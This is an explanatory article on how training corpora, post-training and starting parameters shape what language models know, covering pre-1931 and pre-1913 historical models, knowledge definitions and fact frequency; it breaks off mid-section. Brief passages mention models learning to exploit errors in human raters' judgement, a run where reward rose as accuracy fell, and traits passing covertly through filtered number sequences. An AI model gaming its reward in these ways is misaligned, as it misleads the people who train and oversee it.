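# How training data and information sources shape what a learned system knows

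## What does it mean for a learned system to know something, and where can it get information?

A learning system is a computer program that gets most of its abilities from data. Its programmers write a general learning procedure, which sets the many numbers, called parameters or weights, that the program's answers depend on. The most familiar today are large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they are the main subject here.

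Expert systems, an older approach to artificial intelligence that spread in the 1970s and 1980s, stored knowledge as explicit if–then rules. Engineers wrote the rules by hand after interviewing a doctor or other specialist, and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, drew conclusions from them. A person could check whether the program contained a particular fact by looking for the rule, and could correct it by editing that rule.

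If a language model can name the author of *A Room of One's Own*, it is because training moved its parameters to values that make "Virginia Woolf" a likely continuation of certain texts. Nobody typed the fact in, and no line in the model states it. Reading the fact from the parameters is hard, so researchers mostly find out what a model knows by asking it questions. Their conclusions depend on what they count as knowing.

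### One step of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The right answer is the token that comes next in the training text, which here is "all".

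The next thing to compute is the loss, a number for how badly the model did:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the true token)

With the natural logarithm, the loss is zero when the true token has a probability of 1, 0.69 at 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1, and 4.61 at 0.01. The model in the example gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so its loss is 0.82. The loss doesn't depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the wrong tokens. But the probabilities have to add up to one, so raising the true token's probability lowers the total for the others.

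The last part of the step changes the parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

new value = old value − learning rate × (change in loss per unit change in the parameter)

The learning rate is small so that no single step overwrites what the model learned in earlier steps. The procedure then moves to the next token, continuing from the real text rather than the model's prediction.

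Each update averages the loss over a large batch of tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI's 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. That works out to a little under 700,000 updates. A sentence stating an obscure fact therefore shares its update with millions of unrelated tokens.

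Next-word prediction needs no human labels, because the next word of the text is the answer. The corpus, the body of text on which a model trains, can therefore be very large. The loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the text, not whether the text is true. Suppose a phrase occurs a hundred times in a corpus, followed by "Berlin" ninety times and "Hamburg" ten. A model gets the lowest loss by giving Berlin a probability of 0.9 and Hamburg 0.1, whichever is correct. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses these frequencies, called the empirical next-token distribution, to connect a model's behaviour to its data. Long phrases mostly occur once or never, so a model cannot rely on counts alone and has to generalise from similar text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the same procedure can teach a model that the square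 root of 4 is 2 and, from enough sentences beginning "The professor said that he", that professors are men.

### Pretraining, post-training and use

Pretraining repeats the step above over the whole corpus and produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, divides post-training into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss as pretraining. In preference tuning, it learns to produce responses that a learned judge rates highly, and that judge is usually trained on people's choices between two outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the judge is an ordinary program, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer.

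Olmo 3 went through all of these. Ettinger and colleagues report how long each took for the first 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | about 44 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens per run of higher-quality text, with many mathematics, code and question-answering tasks | about 1.5 days |
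| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including long documents | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses with written-out reasoning | about 2 days |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of contrasting responses | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems with a reward for each attempt | about 5 days |

Each row of the table describes something that changes a model's parameters. When a finished model answers a question, its parameters stay the same, and according to Jurafsky and Martin, only the context and the activations change. Activations are the temporary values the network computes on the way to an answer. A model can still learn a new task from two or three solved examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but it loses what it learned once those examples are no longer in the context.

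A model can therefore have a fact available in two ways. Parametric knowledge is what it can use from its parameters without consulting anything. In-context information is what it receives while it works, such as a prompt, a retrieved web page, or the output of a tool. Parametric knowledge is always available but stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which no text is meant to be in the corpus. In-context information can be from the same day, but there is far less room for it. Olmo 3 accepts up to about 65,000 tokens at once, roughly one part in 85 million of its pretraining data.

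Asking a model the same question with and without the source document can show whether its answer came from the context or its parameters. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) did this with documents about invented events and questions about them, all written by a language model. If the tested model can answer only with the document in the prompt, the answer came from the context. If it can also answer without the document, either its parameters already held the answer or the question was easy to guess.

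Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to what the base model could already do. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* adopts the view that it mostly raises the chance of a useful answer on the first try and does little to extend the model's reasoning. A controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), found real gains from reinforcement learning, measured by whether any of 128 attempts succeeds, but only where pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. These positions are closer than they sound, since in both of them what post-training can add depends on pretraining. Both concern reasoning and may not apply to factual knowledge.

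### Four sources of information

A learned system can get information from its training corpus, from what it receives in context, from human feedback and from direct tests. These sources do not correspond one-to-one with the stages of training. The corpus affects the system only through its parameters, and in-context information affects it only during use, unless a developer later saves that information and trains on it. Feedback and test results can change the parameters or only enter the context. A developer can collect thousands of ratings and train on them, which changes the parameters, but a user's correction halfway through a conversation lasts only as long as the conversation. A failed unit test can likewise be used as a training signal or be given to the model as text in its context.

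The corpus is expensive, and the developer pays for it in advance. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 56-day run cost $2.75 million, mostly for pretraining, assuming $2 per processor-hour. That figure leaves out the cost of finding a recipe that worked and of making the data, which can be surprisingly expensive. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating synthetic data for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family took about 4.9 million processor-hours. The 56-day run used 1,024 processors, for a total of about 1.4 million processor-hours. The comparison is rough because the processors were of different types and the synthetic data served several models.

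The developer has most of the control over the corpus, and decides what to collect, filter and repeat. These judgements have side effects. Quality filters often favour text that resembles Wikipedia, and Jurafsky and Martin report that automatic toxicity filters wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of African American English. The people who wrote the text have less control. Website owners can post a notice asking crawlers to stay away, and many more now do, but the legal status of these notices is unclear in many countries. The legal position of training on copyrighted books is also unclear, at least when a model's output competes with them. Users of the finished model have no control over its corpus.

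Supplying information in context requires no training run, but the model has to process the information again every time. Control over this source is spread more widely than control over any of the others. The developer writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes whatever the user types; the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. The user adds a question and perhaps some documents. If the model searches the web, part of its context comes from whoever wrote the pages it finds, who may be unknown to both the developer and the user.

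Each human judgement used as feedback takes someone's time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists many forms of feedback, including comparisons of two outputs, rankings, numerical scores, corrections and comments in plain language. Human feedback is useful because some goals, such as making a robot helpful around the house, are very hard to write down as a formula, but people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate. To stretch a limited number of judgements, developers commonly train a reward model, a second network that predicts what the raters would have said, and use it to score the rest. Whoever picks the raters and the questions has control over the feedback, and the raters have some too. A system that trains on approval can also learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

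A direct test is an action whose result comes back from the world or from a program, such as running code or an experiment. Someone has to build the check, and after that the cost is mostly computing. Extending the Olmo team's reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 processors would have cost around $226,000 at the same assumed price, though part of that run also used rewards that no simple check can supply. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another language model, explains that its team preferred programmatic checks to human feedback because every problem in the training set had an unambiguous check. The team therefore didn't need a reward model, whose noise might obscure the signal.

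The person who writes a test decides what counts as success, but not whether a given attempt succeeds. Flattery is therefore less likely to earn a good result from a test than from a person, but tests can still fail. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Some "verifiable" rewards are also less direct than the name suggests. Checking an answer against a key, for example, works only if someone has written a correct key.

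### What counts as knowing

By the simplest definition, a language model knows a fact if it can supply the key word missing from a statement of that fact. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this definition. But the result can depend on the wording, so the same model can count as both knowing and not knowing a fact. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg".

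A more useful working definition is that a system knows a fact to the extent that it can use it correctly across different tasks and differently worded questions. This definition makes knowledge a matter of degree and excludes two things that can look like knowledge when the system is asked only one question.

A model may recite a passage from its corpus word for word and still be unable to use its contents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues test these abilities separately. For verbatim memorization, they give the model the first part of a training text and check whether it produces the rest exactly. For factual memorization, they ask questions about facts that appeared in the model's training data only inside documents. For example, a model might be trained on an encyclopedia-style article about cats' eyes, and a user might then ask it why cats see so well in the dark. Their experiments suggest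 that the conditions that produce recitation may not be the ones that produce usable facts.

The other is a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing succeeds one time in four, while five independent guesses would all succeed about one time in a thousand. Rewording the question therefore helps, but not enough, because a model's guesses are not independent. A model that answers "Berlin" to anything about German cities will pass every rewording of the question about Germany's capital. It will fail when asked for the country's largest port, which is Hamburg, so the definition requires different tasks as well as different words. Confidence is a further clue. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing something only if it gives that answer much more weight than the alternatives. How far to trust such confidence depends on calibration, the agreement between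 confidence and accuracy.

On the strictest definition of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues consider, a system that knows a fact must also believe everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Because these answers conflict, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals by the strict definition. It does know this by a looser definition, which requires only that the belief usually lead to correct predictions about relevant matters. The looser definition seems better for practical purposes, since plenty of people would give the same four answers.

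Philosophers may not be satisfied with this working definition. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and 60% of the philosophers disagreed with the looser, predictive definition, although the survey's wording may have put some of them off. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers answered no and 11% yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. Much of that disagreement is over whether knowledge requires a justification, or an honest aim at the truth, as well as a correct answer. The working definition requires only performance that an experimenter can measure, and takes no position on this question or on whether a model understands anything as a person does.

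## How much of what a system knows comes from its data rather than its code?

One of the simplest language models is a program that counts how often each word in its corpus comes directly after each other word. Given a prompt, it looks up the last word and continues with the word that most often followed it in the corpus.

Suppose one copy of this program gets three sentences from the 1920s, when a computer was a person who did calculations for a living: "The computer wrote. The computer wrote. The computer rested." Another copy gets three modern sentences: "The computer crashed. The computer crashed. The computer restarted." Given the prompt "The computer", the first copy continues with "wrote" and the second with "crashed", each with a probability of two thirds. Both copies run the same code, so the difference comes entirely from the data.

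There are also things this program can't learn from any corpus. Suppose both corpora contain a million copies of "The key near the door is old" and a million of "The keys near the door are old". The choice between "is" and "are" depends on a word four places back, but the program predicts the verb only from "door". It gives each verb a probability of 0.5, so its loss on the verb stays at 0.69 however many of these sentences it trains on.

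A version that counted five-word sequences could learn the rule, but it would need far more data. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and almost none of them occur in any corpus. A million sentences about keys near the door would give this version no counts for keys near the window.

Modern language models take in thousands of words at once and generalise across similar phrases, so their code rules out much less. To find out how much of a model's knowledge depends on the corpus, researchers can keep the code fixed and change the data.

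### One design, two corpora

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe an experiment of this kind. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin on FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, using the same architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers and parameters) and the same amount of computation.

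The twin did better on average, but the size of the gap depended on the subject. It was clearly ahead on tests of general knowledge, though removing the many questions that make no sense from the standpoint of 1930 cut the gap by about half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, presumably because both corpora contain plenty of ordinary sentences and sums, even though they have very little text in common.

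Programming was the hardest test, because the older corpus contains no computer code. Levine and colleagues showed both kinds of model a few example Python programs, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example in the prompt. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which required some ability it had not learned from code.

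The cutoff also shows in the probabilities the model assigns to text. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie, in bits per byte (the loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes). Events after 1930 were more improbable than earlier ones, with the sharpest rise in the 1950s and 1960s and a plateau after that. Asked to describe the world of 2026, talkie predicted a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railways, and steamships that travel between London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

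The same thing happens in another language and with much smaller models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) compares Polish models trained only on text from before 1918 with ordinary modern ones, using 14 period terms and 14 later terms. The historical models needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for the later terms than for the period terms, which makes each byte of a later term eight or nine times less probable. For the modern models, the later terms were slightly easier to predict.

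### What else differed between the twins

Removing the anachronistic questions left about half of the knowledge gap, and one of several possible causes of the remainder is the quality of the text. Nothing was published digitally in 1930, so talkie's entire corpus consists of transcriptions from paper, mostly by software that makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. A simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which would contaminate talkie's corpus.

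The models learned very different amounts even though the code and the books were the same. What a model learns from its data depends on how readable the data is as well as on what facts it contains.

The web pages and old court decisions in these corpora also cover different topics in different proportions, and a question can concern something that people knew in 1930 but rarely wrote about. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that every available model differs from a historical one in more than its cutoff. They also warn that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably work, so researchers can't avoid the problem by comparing one model under two different instructions.

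A third complication is that some later text got into talkie's corpus, through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. These leaks make talkie look more modern than it should, so the experiment may instead slightly understate how much the corpus matters.

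The wording of a test can also put a historical model at a disadvantage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, checked this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed scenes that needed modern knowledge and rewrote others in the style of the 1800s, changing baking cookies to baking biscuits at the hearth, for example. Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model, and rose from 36% to 40% for their historical model. Talkie's score hardly changed, so unfamiliar wording probably explains little of its gap, at least on this kind of question.

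### A model from 1913

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a historical model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its corpus has about 54 billion tokens, 98% of them from Harvard Library's books. Because that is little text for a model of this size, training went through the corpus about two and a half times.

To compare historical models with different cutoffs, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events, dated from 1700 to 2025, from Wikipedia's timelines. Events were more surprising to each historical model from around its cutoff onwards, but there was no such rise for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta. They then asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. An answer passed the strict standard if it gave the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question.

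The chat version of talkie passed the test for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM for 6.2%. For events after the cutoff, no model passed on more than 0.1%. This contrast is strong evidence that factual knowledge comes from the corpus. But the low scores before the cutoff show that a model can fail to recall an event even when its corpus covers the period. The gap between talkie and TypewriterLM is harder to interpret, because talkie is nearly twice as large, was trained on more text and had different post-training.

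Post-training had a surprisingly large effect. Before it, talkie passed the recall test for only 2.9% of the early events. Some of the improvement might come from new facts, because Levine and colleagues included period encyclopedias in the post-training material. Most of it probably comes from learning to answer questions at all, which a base model does poorly. A low recall score can therefore mean that facts are missing or that the model can't produce them in the required form.

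Luo and colleagues tried hard to keep later text out but still found leaks. Their filter used the date in the library's catalogue, which for a journal may be the year the series began, so volumes from decades later got through. The model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

### Does a model of the past need a corpus from the past?

If a model's knowledge comes from its data, a model trained only on old text should be the best guide to how people wrote in the past. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chronologic* with 866 questions drawn from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930, and the answer depended on how they measured it.

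In one version of the test, researchers compare the probability a model gives to an authentic answer with the probabilities it gives to wrong or anachronistic ones, without having it write anything. Talkie did best of the models tested, which included its web-trained twin. At filling in missing phrases and sentences, talkie chose correctly 39.5% of the time and the twin 18.2%. On knowledge and inference, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%. Each twin therefore does better on text from its own era, so scanning errors can't have simply made talkie worse at everything.

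Underwood and colleagues also took Qwen 2.5 7B, a modern model with about half of talkie's parameters, and trained it further on period text. Its score on missing phrases and sentences rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to talkie's, while its knowledge score fell slightly, from 37.0% to 34.4%. The limited extra training seems to have changed the wording the model predicts without adding to its facts about the period.

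In the other version, models write their own answers, and automatic judges score them by assessing the content and estimating when each answer might have been written. The results look very different.

| Model | Filling gaps (0–100) | Writing in a set context (0–100) | Knowledge and inference (0–100) | Average error in apparent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 years |
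| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 84.2 years |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 years |

GPT-6 Astra, a large commercial model from OpenAI, beats talkie on every measure in the table, including the one that seems most likely to favour a model with no modern text. This isn't evidence against the importance of data, because talkie was trained on a century of prose but may not have learned to tell one decade from another, and a modern corpus can include old books as well as later writing about them. Astra also differs from talkie in size, post-training and its use of written-out reasoning, so the table can't show how much of its lead comes from data.

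Talkie keeps a small advantage on one measure of style. Underwood and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish authentic period prose from text by language models. Talkie scored about 32 out of 100, Astra 24, and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 88. According to Underwood and colleagues, modern models still exaggerate the past, with too many "thees" and "thous" and women who are too pious.

### Do models with the same data end up the same?

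The twins show that one design learns different things from different data. Betker (2023) made a stronger claim in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a short blog post that researchers still quote. He argued that models trained on the same data end up with the same knowledge, even if their designs differ. In almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, he had noticed that very different kinds of image generator produced the same images once they were large enough and had trained for long enough on the same dataset. He concluded that a model's behaviour depends on its dataset and "nothing else", and that names like ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

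That version is too strong. The word-pair program will never learn which verb goes with "keys", on any dataset. A neural network with no mechanism for combining information across tokens has the same problem, because it can't use the earlier words of a sentence. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, combines this information through a mechanism called attention. Betker's claim also assumes enough parameters and enough training time, but every real training run stops somewhere, and a better design learns more with the same parameters and training time.

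Betker later narrowed the claim, saying he had meant networks with the same basic components, both large enough and trained for long enough. By behaviour, he meant a model's typical responses. His example was two pairs of models, all trained to the same score on a standard knowledge test. The first pair would be a transformer and a Mamba model, which handles long text differently, both trained on the same public collection of text. The second would be two transformers, one trained on that collection and the other on Reddit comments. Betker would bet heavily that the first pair would give nearly identical responses and the second pair quite different ones.

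This is a reasonable prediction, but he gave no results for it, and the example assumes part of the answer. Requiring equal test scores hides the difference between two designs when one needs three times as much data or computing to reach the same score. The prediction then covers only the style and typical answers of models with equal ability, and the talkie twins support the part about different datasets.

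In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and varied how much training data each pair shared. They then compared the networks' internal activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score with a maximum of 1. For image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-100 dataset, the trend line rises from about 0.45 when the pair shared no images to 0.57 when they shared all of them. For small language models trained on Shakespeare, it rises from 0.80 to 0.87.

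The networks were more alike internally when they shared more training data, but they still differed when their data was identical. This result weakens the broadest reading of Betker's claim. It doesn't refute the narrower reading, which concerns only what large models produce, because two networks can give similar answers by different internal routes. Even networks with no training examples in common were fairly similar, which suggests that the particular examples matter less than the kind of data they come from.

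### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) takes that idea much further, proposing that large networks converge on the same internal picture of the world even when they train on entirely different data, such as photographs and text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of objects on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a good enough model of either should recover the same structure.

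Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking whether they treat the same items as similar. They don't compare activations number by number, because each network arranges them differently. They give captioned pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they list the other pictures with the most similar activations, and they make the same kind of list for its caption. The score is the average fraction of items that appear on both lists, counting a picture and its caption as the same item. In a set of 1,000 pictures, two random lists of ten would score about 0.01.

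According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the experiment covered five vision models and 11 language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its lists of neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, so two lists of ten would share fewer than two neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining 0.84 is mostly noise or a real difference.

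Their theoretical argument shows how pictures and text could lead to the same place. It concerns networks that learn to tell things that occur close together from random pairs. For an ideal learner of this kind, the similarity of two items a and b depends on a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If snow and sledges each appear in 5% of scenes, they would appear together in 0.25% by chance. If they actually appear together in 2%, that is eight times as often, so their PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, pictures of snow and sledges would occur together exactly as often as the words do, and both learners would arrive at the same similarities.

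The real world doesn't meet that condition. A description of a total eclipse leaves out most of the experience, and no photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that agreement between two models is limited by the information their data has in common. They support this with their finding that longer, more detailed captions raised the scores. The computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros makes the same point as an objection. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain similar information by design, and that people go to art museums rather than just read the catalogue.

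Another, more ordinary explanation for why models resemble each other is that their developers use much of the same data. Many language models train on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Convergence between such models could mean that they are all getting better at predicting the quirks of the same text. Li and colleagues found that such overlap does increase similarity. In another of their experiments, pairs of networks trained on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but with different labels, so that one might learn to recognise shapes and the other digits. Similarity rose as the two tasks became more alike, which fits a different part of the Platonic hypothesis. It rose most reliably when the pairs shared more data and more tasks. Both explanations probably contain some truth, although these networks were small and may not behave like commercial ones.

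Overlap in training data explains less of the match between vision and language models, because photographs and text have no files in common. The main dispute about this match is how to measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the actual similarity has not changed. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on how close they are.

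*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had already found only a very weak trend with CKA. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that a vision model and a language model still agree much less than two models of the same kind.

The hypothesis has therefore held up only in a modest form, which is that large models trained on different data tend to agree about which things are similar to which. That would help to explain why talkie and its twin had such similar abilities in language and numeracy. But it gives no reason to expect two models to share a particular fact, such as who won the Second World War, which is missing from the data of a model trained only on text up to 1930.

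### What the code contributes

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that data alone cannot determine what a system should predict about a new case. Suppose each item has three yes-or-no features, making eight possible items, and a system has seen the correct labels for six of them. The other two can be labeled in four ways, all of which fit the data. If all four are equally likely, any method of guessing gets one of the two labels right on average. More generally, Wolpert proved that every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when results are averaged over all possible rules that could have produced the labels.

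To do better than chance, a system has to favour some rules over others before it sees the data. This preference, which researchers call an inductive bias, has to come from the system's design. The word-pair program has a crude one, which is that only the previous word matters. The theorem doesn't show that every problem needs its own specialised method, though it is sometimes used to argue this. Its average includes a vast number of worlds with no regularities, unlike the actual world, where a single general preference for simple patterns might work well on most problems. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks have such a preference, and that it gets stronger as they grow.

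The design also affects how much data and computing a model needs to learn. Huh and colleagues expect different methods to converge in the long run, but they accept that some need much less of both than others. In practice this may decide whether a model learns something at all, because data can be limited. Luo and colleagues, for example, had a limited supply of old books and had already used it more than twice over. Developers also choose the number of parameters, which limits how much a model can store.

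The starting values of the parameters also matter, and they are neither part of the corpus nor quite part of the code. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write long sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences so that they contained only numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

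The effect mostly disappeared when the second model came from a different family. Such a model learned little from the sequences beyond the numbers that a human reader would see. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate the other on any material moves its parameters towards the other's, at least for a small enough step. The preference for owls is transferred along with everything else. In a model that starts from different parameters, the same change would have a different effect.

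A system's starting parameters can come from earlier data, as they did for the owl models, which had already been pretrained. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in small networks for recognising handwritten digits, whose starting parameters were random. A network trained only on another's responses to meaningless noise learned to recognise more than half of real digits, provided both had started from the same random parameters. So two systems with identical code can learn different things from the same dataset if their starting parameters differ.

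These results support a narrower claim than Betker's. It covers large networks that can learn long-range patterns in text and are trained from independent starting points to a similar level of general ability. The particular facts these networks learn, and the words and style they tend to use, depend mainly on their data. Their general command of language depends much less on which large corpus they were trained on, as long as it was readable. The evidence is good for models with the same design and different corpora, such as talkie and its twin, but thinner for models with different designs and the same corpus.

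## When does a statement in the training text become knowledge the model can use?

A model may be unable to use a fact that is in its training text, as TypewriterLM's poor recall of events before 1913 showed.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence". The first time the model is trained on it, the update makes "Florence" very slightly more probable after "Dante was born in".

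Over the following weeks, updates from other sentences that link Dante and Florence push the model's parameters in the same direction. Updates from unrelated text change the same parameters and may undo some of the progress. Finally, a user asks, "In what city was the poet Dante born?" This wording may not appear anywhere in the corpus, so the model needs a connection between Dante and Florence that works in other sentences too, not just after "Dante was born in".

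### How often the fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to measure how much repetition matters in full-sized corpora. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text with software that recognises the names of people, places and things. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. They then tested models trained on these corpora with trivia questions. The largest version of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

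These counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. They also retrained a model without the relevant documents, and it did worse on those questions, which is evidence that frequency is a cause. There is weaker evidence against the possibility that questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human raters did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they could consult the relevant Wikipedia page, so their results show that the answers were easy to look up rather than easy to remember.

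Collecting more text might not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that mostly the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Larger models do better, but Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that competitive accuracy on rare facts would require around a quadrillion parameters. That estimate assumes that only size improves, but on PopQA, a test mostly about obscure subjects, the newer OLMo-2-1B scores 13.9%, while the larger Pythia-1.4B scores 8.7%.

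Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's design changes the effect. In *From Data to Knowledge*, they trained eight small models, with four different architectures and between 172 million and 432 million parameters, on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact in a multiple-choice test, they counted the sentences that contained both its subject and its answer. The models scored 79% to 89% on facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26% to 33% on the rest.

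They also fitted a formula for the probability that a model answers correctly after x matching sentences:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α describes how efficiently a model learns from repetition, and ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. For the most efficient model, a Llama design with 360 million parameters, the formula gives an accuracy of 12% for a fact with no matching sentences, 34% for ten, 49% for a hundred and 62% for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of sentences removes about a quarter of the remaining errors. The formula underestimates accuracy on very common facts, where this model scored 85%. Those facts make up about 3% of the test, so they had little influence on the fit.

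Searching the training text for a name misses many mentions and can pick up wrong ones. A page about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo" or "the team", and "Buffalo" may also mean the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by labelling 400 million mentions in the English Wikipedia with the person, place or thing they refer to. It then trained 12 models, in three sizes up to a billion parameters, on one, two, four or six passes through the text without the labels.

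The best predictor of whether the LMEnt models answered a PopQA question correctly was the number of training passages that mentioned the subject and the answer together. This count predicted accuracy better than the number of mentions of either one alone or the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. The models answered about 66% of the questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% overall.

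The studies disagree about which facts larger models are better at. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts with at least 100 joint mentions, with little difference on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on the rarer facts, with no consistent difference on the most common ones. The tests may explain part of the disagreement. Gottesman and colleagues' LMEnt models had to produce the answer themselves, while Christoph and colleagues' models only had to rank it above the alternatives, which a model can do with a much weaker memory of the fact.

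### When the fact appears

Gottesman and colleagues could also tell which facts appeared at each point in training. They tested one of their billion-parameter models every 20,000 steps. A fact counted as learned if the model started answering at least one question about it correctly, and as forgotten if it stopped doing so.

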